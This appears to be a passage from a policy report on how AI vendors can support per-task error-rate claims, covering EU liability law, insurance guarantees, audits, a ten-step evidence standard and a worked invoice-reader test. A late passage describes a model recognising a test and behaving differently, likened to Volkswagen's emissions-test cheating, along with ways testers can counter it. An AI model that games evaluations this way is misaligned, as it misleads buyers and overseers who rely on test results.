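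A developer can't test for a failure nobody has imagined, but it can insure against the cost, so its duty to compensate can reasonably extend further than its duty to test. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers defective products, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

### Objections to a duty of evidence

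Small vendors would pay more per customer for evidence than large ones. Purnell and Thierer argue that a patchwork of state AI rules raises compliance costs and discourages smaller firms and startups, and requiring evidence could add to those costs. Almost any vendor can manage to check 299 invoices, which takes about 25 hours. But if a lawyer needs an hour to check each answer and charges $200, the same test costs about $60,000. That is $3,000 per customer for a vendor with 20 customers, and $3 per customer for one with 20,000. The small vendor can instead advertise an error rate "under 5%", which takes 59 cases without an error and costs about $12,000. Industry groups could also share the cost of building test sets, if they kept the final cases secret from vendors.

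Protecting trade secrets gives vendors little reason to withhold an error rate, but details of the errors are more sensitive. A list of the frauds that a detector missed would help criminals. Under the EU directive, courts can handle similar conflicts by limiting who sees a confidential document or attends a hearing, or by allowing access only to a redacted copy. A vendor could similarly publish its error rates and show individual failures only to serious buyers under a confidentiality agreement.

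Vendors may also object that a new model will soon make any test out of date. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), in a comment to the FTC, cites the schedules on which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI retire their models. Such schedules let a vendor plan its next test before it has to switch models. With four updates a year, the invoice reader would need about 100 hours of checking. The objection is stronger for products that need expert graders, because a vendor might keep an older, worse model to avoid paying for a new test. The vendor could instead release the new version without a reliability figure and advertise one once it had the results.

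Delay can harm people as well. If clerks get 2% of invoices wrong and a new product gets 0.5% wrong, each month of delay causes 150 avoidable errors at a company with 10,000 monthly invoices. If the product gets 4% wrong, releasing it a month early adds 200 errors. Without a test, nobody knows which is the case. A duty that applies only to claims needn't delay a sale, since the vendor can sell first and advertise a figure later. Requiring test results for high-stakes uses could delay sales, which is a good reason to keep the list of those uses short and to allow supervised trials.

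Free-speech objections are stronger against mandatory disclosure than against a rule that applies only to claims. The Cato Institute urged the FTC to use restraint and to consider how its accuracy statement would affect expression. Purnell and Thierer would rely on generally applicable fraud law, and note that users can learn about a product's bias from published research and professional reviews. Under a rule that applies only to claims, a vendor can avoid the duty by making no claim, and American courts don't protect misleading advertising. Requiring vendors to disclose results or use a "not measured" label does compel speech. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, governments can generally require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the burden isn't undue, though later rulings have made courts stricter.

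People can check an error rate only if they agree on what counts as an error, so lawmakers should require error rates from vendors only for tasks that have a stated definition of failure. Professional reviews can't replace these figures, because a reviewer who tries a product for an afternoon can't measure an error rate below 1%.

### Guarantees backed by insurance

Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify. The seller can then offer a guarantee against an event the buyer can see, such as a breakdown. For the invoice reader, that event could be a wrong payment. If the vendor pays $50 for each invoice it gets wrong out of the 8,820 a month, a 0.6% error rate costs it about $2,650 a month, and a 2% rate costs about $8,800. A bad vendor would therefore pay more than a good one to offer the same guarantee, though it could copy the good one's advertisement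 for free.

An insurer that backs the guarantee has a reason to test the product carefully, because its own money is at stake. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London were offering cover, developed by the startup Armilla, for chatbot errors. The cover could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. This protects a customer if the product gets worse, but not if it was poor from the start.

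Grossman's argument requires the chance of a breakdown to depend only on the seller's quality. With AI products, it also depends on the buyer, who may send in bad scans or stop checking results once someone else pays for mistakes. Insurers will therefore want exclusions and deductibles, each of which makes a guarantee a weaker signal of quality. Insurance also works badly for errors that nobody notices, such as a missing detail in a medical note. A faulty model update could also hit every customer at once, which is harder to insure than scattered accidents. Guarantees are a good alternative to published evidence for countable financial errors, but a poor one for most clinical work.

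### Certification and outside audits

Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies already use standards such as SOC 2, which covers security controls, as a rough guide to a vendor's practices, because no comparable scheme covers how an AI model behaves. A certificate that a company manages its testing well doesn't give a buyer an error rate, and even one based on a product test usually shows only that the product passed.

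Auditors also have a reason to please the vendor that hires them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. An AI certification scheme could use the same arrangement. It would cost more than a vendor's own test, so it makes most sense for high-stakes uses and for claims that are too difficult for buyers to check.

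### Liability after harm

If companies had to pay for all the harm their products cause, they would have a strong reason to measure errors even without advertising rules. The EU's new product liability rules will move partway towards this for products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A manufacturer will be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and software will count as a product, including software used over the internet. If a faulty component makes a product defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the company that built it into the product. A patient harmed by an AI tool could therefore pursue both the vendor and the model's developer if the model itself was defective.

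Small software companies that supply a component can agree in advance that the company using it won't pass the cost back to them. This doesn't help a small vendor that builds on a large developer's model, because the vendor uses the component rather than supplying it.

The rules also make defects easier for claimants to prove. A court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe, so "AI can make mistakes" won't be a complete defence. In most member states, manufacturers can escape liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. A vendor therefore can't use this defence merely because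 it chose not to look for defects.

For most of the products in this report, though, the directive will do little. It defines a defect by the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and explicitly not by fitness for use. It compensates individuals but not companies, and it excludes purely financial losses and damage to property or data used for work. A company that pays the wrong supplier because of a misread invoice therefore can't claim compensation under it. Even for injuries, it's unclear what error rate would make a product defective. If a note-taker records the wrong drug in one note in 1,000, and human typists do so in one in 500, a court could reasonably decide either way.

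Older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. A software update can count as a substantial modification if it changes a product's functions or risks, so a medical note-taker sold in 2025 might come under the new rules when its vendor installs a new model. National law will also vary at first. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing the necessary laws and that five countries had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Finland plans to keep excluding the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge.

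The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness caused harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

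Kokalari's argument is weak for task-level reliability, because the Act's accuracy duties cover only high-risk systems and don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. But even under a new liability law, victims would have to discover the error, connect it to the product and decide it was worth suing over. A company that loses $90 on each of a hundred misread invoices is unlikely to do all three.

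## An evidence standard for per-task claims

Buyers, insurers and courts could judge an error rate more easily if they agreed on what evidence it needs. Regulators have mostly left this open. El Filali and Bedar note that the EU's AI Act and NIST's voluntary risk framework both treat evaluation as essential but don't specify benchmarks, metrics or methods. They see this as restraint, because AI changes so quickly that detailed rules would soon be outdated. But without naming benchmarks, a standard can still set rules for the evidence, such as how to draw test cases and how to allow for chance, that don't need rewriting when a developer releases a new model.

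The standard below has three grades of evidence and ten steps. Most of the steps come from existing rules or published guidance. The three grades and the combination of steps are a synthesis that no regulator has adopted.

### Three grades of evidence

The grade depends on the worst error the product is likely to make in the advertised use, and on whether anyone can undo it.

| Worst likely error | Evidence needed | Example |
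|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to undo | Documented tests by the vendor | Sorting invoices into folders |
| Expensive or hard to undo | A test on unseen cases that somebody else could reproduce | Paying invoices with no clerk involved |
| Injures people or costs them rights | An independent test, then monitoring in use | Writing medical notes, screening benefit claims |

The same software can need different evidence for different uses, because some errors do more harm and are harder to undo than others. A clerk can move a misfiled invoice in seconds, but a company may never recover a payment to a fraudster. A marketer who checks her own copy with an AI-text detector loses little if it is wrong. If a college uses the same detector to accuse students, a student could lose a degree over an error, so a vendor that sells to colleges would need an independent test.

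Existing rules already tie the evidence required to the possible consequences. The FTC weighs the harm a false claim would do, and the FDA sorts medical devices by risk. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, also bases the choice of tests on risk. Caban applies the same idea to graders, setting a minimum alpha of 0.80 for deploying a product, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.67 for exploratory tests.

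For the lowest grade, the vendor can use its own staff and cases, provided it publishes the number of cases, the number of errors and what it counted as an error. The middle grade requires cases that the product's engineers have never seen. For the highest grade, the vendor shouldn't be able to choose the cases or withdraw the results, and someone has to keep checking the product after the sale. Suppose a vendor claims that 2% of the notes its product writes for a hospital contain a serious error, and the hospital checks 100 random notes a month. If the hospital investigates whenever six or more notes contain a serious error, it will have a false alarm in about 1.5% of months, and it will catch a rise to 8% in about 82% of months. At 15 minutes a note, the checking takes 25 hours a month.

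### The ten steps

The international guide discussed earlier, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), is the most recent general guidance on running such tests. The table gives the closest existing source for each step.

| Step | Closest existing source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim for one job | FDA rules on intended use | Binding for medical devices |
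| 2. Define errors and their severity | International guide | Voluntary |
| 3. Draw cases from the claimed use | FTC's Workado order | Binding on Workado |
| 4. Keep the cases from the vendor | White House memorandum M-25-22 | Advice to federal agencies |
| 5. Test the product as sold | GSA's AI clause | A right of agencies under new contracts |
| 6. Check the graders | International guide, Caban | Voluntary |
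| 7. Repeat the runs | International guide | Voluntary |
| 8. Report subgroups and severe errors | EU AI Act, for subgroups | Due in December 2027 for listed high-risk uses |
| 9. Require the upper bound to meet the claim | FDA's draft on AI devices | Draft |
| 10. Keep the records | FTC's Workado order | Binding on Workado |

The ninth step would change most advertisements, because vendors usually publish the measured average, which can look better than the product's true rate just by chance. The synthesis extends the FDA's draft approach from medical devices to office software.

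### The invoice reader, completed

The vendor of the hypothetical invoice reader has built version 4.3 on a new model. It wants to advertise that the product gets "under 1% of invoices" wrong when it handles them without a clerk, which puts the claim in the middle grade.

The vendor first writes down the claim, keeping its earlier definition of a wrong invoice and counting an error in the total or bank account as severe. It also sets the number of cases and the pass mark before the test. The international network calls this preregistration and considers it best practice.

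An outside testing firm then draws 1,200 invoices at random from those submitted by 40 customers, with their permission. It uses only invoices that arrived after the vendor had finished version 4.3, so the engineers can't have tuned the product on them. It keeps the blurred scans and odd layouts, because customers will send those too.

The firm runs the product at its default settings and through the same hosting company that customers will use. The hosting company matters because, as the international network warns, the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts. For example, a host may run a compressed version to save money.

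Two clerks check each result separately, and a third settles disagreements. At five minutes an invoice, the first two together need about 167 hours for 1,000 invoices. To measure their agreement, Caban recommends Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, but only if the same two clerks score every item. If several clerks take turns, the firm needs a different measure, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

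The firm runs each invoice five times, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends. The first run decides whether the claim passes, because a customer will submit each invoice only once. The other four show whether the product reads the same invoice consistently. Ordinary software can compare the outputs, so the clerks need to check only the differences. The 5,000 runs still count as 1,000 cases. The comment also suggests varying the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, so the firm could rotate a scan slightly or change the order of the fields.

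By the time the product has handled 1,000 invoices alone, it has referred another 134 to a clerk. Whether those 1,000 support the claim depends on how many it handled incorrectly.

| Wrong out of 1,000 | Measured error rate | 95% upper confidence bound | Supports "under 1%"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | No |
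| 9 | 0.9% | 1.57% | No |

The vendor can have at most four errors. Five are too many, even though the measured rate would then be only half the advertised maximum. A vendor with five errors can still truthfully advertise "under 1.1%", but it can't keep adding invoices until the bound drops below 1%, because it fixed the sample size in advance.

The rule is demanding for the vendor. With 1,000 invoices, a product with a true error rate of 0.25% has an 89% chance of passing, one with a rate of 0.5% has a 44% chance, and one with a rate of 1% has about a 3% chance. If many of the invoices come from the same few suppliers, even four errors may be too many.

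Keller and colleagues show that more elaborate statistical models can often narrow the margin of error for this kind of figure. But the models need extra assumptions about the test items, so a plain count with an exact bound is easier to defend in an advertisement.

Suppose that the firm finds four errors. The vendor can then publish this:

> Version 4.3, at its default settings, gets under 1% of the invoices it handles without a clerk wrong. In November 2026 an outside firm tested it on invoices drawn at random from 40 customers. Version 4.3 referred 134 to a clerk. Of the 1,000 it handled alone, 4 were wrong (0.4%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.91%). One of the 4 had a wrong bank account (0.1%, upper bound 0.47%). Two of the 4 were among 100 phone photos (2%, upper bound 6.2%), so we make no claim for photos alone. The 1% figure applies to version 4.3 until November 2027, unless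 we change the product first.

If a buyer's invoices resemble the sample and the product processes 8,820 of them a month on its own, the buyer should expect about nine wrong bank accounts a month and can't rule out about 42. The buyer could not have worked this out from "under 1%", and it is a good reason to check account numbers against a list of approved suppliers before paying. A buyer whose staff photograph paper invoices needs a separate test.

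The testing firm keeps the invoices, every output, the clerks' verdicts, the settings, and the versions of the product, model and test code. The international network recommends keeping full logs as well as the summary, and recording the name of the company hosting the model. The vendor should also keep the records of any earlier test that version 4.3 failed.

### When the evidence expires

Like any accuracy figure, the result expires when the vendor changes the product's model, instructions or tools. The vendor may not know about a change, because the hosting company can alter how it runs a model without renaming it. The vendor can check for such changes by running the same few hundred invoices every week, but it shouldn't use those invoices for a published figure, because its engineers soon become familiar with them.

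Evidence can also expire when the product stays the same but its inputs change. Flehmig and colleagues distinguish two kinds of input change. In one, the documents look different but the right answers follow the same rules, as when a supplier redesigns its invoices. A good product may cope with that. In the other, the rules change, for instance if a new tax means the "tax" field no longer has a single right value. The answers in the old test set are then wrong too.

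Flehmig and colleagues propose software that flags unfamiliar inputs and shows an operator how the AI system reached its output, so the operator can decide whether to step in. The proposal is conceptual, and they acknowledge that flagging every change in appearance can produce many false alarms. It would still help with live work, where nobody has an answer key. The flags show where problems are likely, but the vendor still needs random checks to get an error rate.

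After an update, a vendor may also want to know whether the product has become worse. Suppose a product was right in 95% of cases, and the vendor wants an 80% chance of noticing if a new version has fallen to 90%. Statisticians call that chance the power of the test. If the vendor uses different cases for each version, the number it needs per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

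The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With only 100 cases per version, the vendor would have about a 27% chance of detecting the fall. Smaller changes need far more cases. A fall from 99% to 98% also doubles the error rate, but detecting it takes about 2,300 cases per version.

Running both versions on the same cases requires far fewer cases. Suppose the new version gets 6% of cases wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 1% that the old one got wrong. Accuracy still falls by five percentage points, but the vendor needs only about 220 cases in all to detect the drop. The usual calculation for such pairs is the McNemar test. It is one of several tests in the contents list that Standards Australia publishes for the international specification on measuring classification software.

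A vendor that finds no significant drop in accuracy after an update still hasn't shown that its claim holds. The old version may have met the claim only narrowly, and the update may have made the product worse by too little for the test to detect. To keep advertising "under 1%", the vendor has to repeat the 1,000-invoice test on fresh cases and again find no more than four errors. It can agree on that test with customers before the update, much as device manufacturers do under the FDA's change control plans.

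The one-year limit in the invoice example is a judgement. It guards against slow, unnoticed changes, but no published evidence shows that 12 months is better than six or 18. Products that face fraudsters or frequent changes in the law probably need a shorter limit.

### What current standards cover

The ten members of the international network, which include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United States, wrote their guide for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. The guide doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and other documents cover tests of AI agents. A vendor that collects its own invoices for a test and advertises the result therefore needs more than the guide, although the guide's advice on separate test data, graders and records still applies.

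NIST's draft AI 800-2 is broader because it covers the analysis and reporting of results and applies to agents as well as models. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff but also asked procurement specialists and business managers for comments. The comment period closed in March 2026, and NIST had not mentioned a final version in its evaluation news by late November.

The Princeton researchers, whose work on repeated runs provided much of the earlier evidence on consistency, support the draft's advice to qualify claims. They object that it treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty instead of a basic requirement. They want NIST to make reliability a standard objective alongside capability, and evaluators to say whether a result suits work with human review or without it. These changes would make the final document far more useful for per-task claims, though five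 runs won't always be justified if each takes an agent several hours.

NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, describes a four-stage method for building a custom assessment around an organisation's own goals. This method suits a hospital or bank with specialist staff. But two buyers who design their own assessments can get different figures for the same product, so a vendor can't advertise either figure without explaining how the buyer got it.

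The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published some of what a vendor needs. Their 2025 specification applies existing software-testing standards to AI. Their *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), which is due for revision, covers products that sort things into categories, such as honest and fraudulent invoices, so it fits a fraud detector much better than a chatbot that writes free text.

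NIST has also begun to provide the hidden test data that small vendors and buyers would struggle to collect. NIST (2026) describes a programme in which organisations contribute private datasets, developers submit models for testing on them, and NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty. For example, an association of accountants could contribute its members' invoices, with permission, and many vendors could compare models on them. The programme launched in July with three tests and results for one model, and at first it will accept very few more. It tests models, so a vendor would still have to test the finished product.

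### Where the standard is weakest

The standard can't support a number for very rare disasters, because no vendor can test enough cases. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards doesn't solve this unless their failures are independent. Suppose that the invoice reader gets at most 0.47% of bank accounts wrong, and that a check against approved accounts misses one wrong account in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one invoice in 213,000 leads to a payment to the wrong account. But a fraudster who forges an invoice may also have persuaded a clerk to add the false account to the approved list. If a tenth of the wrong accounts are on the list for this reason, the rate is about one in 2,100, a hundred times higher.

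For such claims, the vendor should publish the number with the argument behind it, including what could make both safeguards fail at once. The vendor can test the list check much more thoroughly than it can test the AI, because the check is ordinary software that follows fixed rules. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such software meets its specification. ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), which was still a draft in February, covers these formal methods along with simulation and testing. But a proof about the list check doesn't show that the list is right, so a vendor that can't support its assumptions should leave the number out.

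Open-ended agent work raises a different problem because experts may disagree about whether the agent succeeded. There is no answer key for a plan to move a company's office, for example. The wording of a question can also affect how much judges agree. In Caban's survey, he and three AI models separately judged 55 papers. They agreed closely on whether a paper reported any measure of agreement that corrects for chance, with an alpha of 0.83. But their estimates of the share of papers whose measures didn't suit their design ranged from 61% to 84%.

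A tester can therefore get firmer results by splitting the job into narrow questions, such as whether the plan stays within the budget, uses real suppliers and meets the lease deadline. The Princeton researchers did something similar with customer-service agents. They had an AI model search the full record of each run for breaches of set rules, quote the evidence and rate the severity. The most common breach for every agent was a wrong charge or refund, which final scores alone wouldn't have revealed. A vendor could use this method to support a claim about wrong refunds if it had checked the AI model's verdicts against people's. It couldn't claim that 95% of office plans are "good" unless qualified graders agreed on what that meant. Caban warns that graders can agree perfectly about a test that doesn't resemble real work, so agreement alone isn't enough.

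Human reviewers can miss an AI product's errors. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A vendor that relies on reviewers should therefore measure what share of errors they catch. If they catch all of 29 planted errors, the vendor can claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of similar errors. To claim at least 98% with the same confidence, the vendor would need them to catch all of 149 planted errors.

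The planted errors have to be about as rare as real ones. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every fifth note stays alert, but may start to skim if only one note in 100 has a mistake. Because planting 29 errors at that rate takes about 2,900 notes, few vendors will run the test properly for every customer. Without evidence from such a test, human review shouldn't move a product into a lower grade.

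If a model recognises a test and behaves differently, the results of all the other steps could be misleading. The international network tells evaluators to report any run in which the model mentions that it may be in a test. But a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure how often this happens. Car makers have deliberately exploited the same weakness in emissions tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected these tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road and found that they were higher than in the tests.

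Testers of AI products can also test them in ordinary conditions. The firm testing the invoice reader could send its cases to the same email address as real ones, at normal times of day, and avoid obviously fake supplier names such as "Test Supplier Ltd". Customers could then check a random sample of live work. If the firm found four errors in 1,000 invoices and the customers later found 15 in 1,000, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time. The customers couldn't tell whether the model had detected the test or the invoices had changed. In either case, the vendor would have to stop advertising an error rate of "under 1%" until it found the cause.
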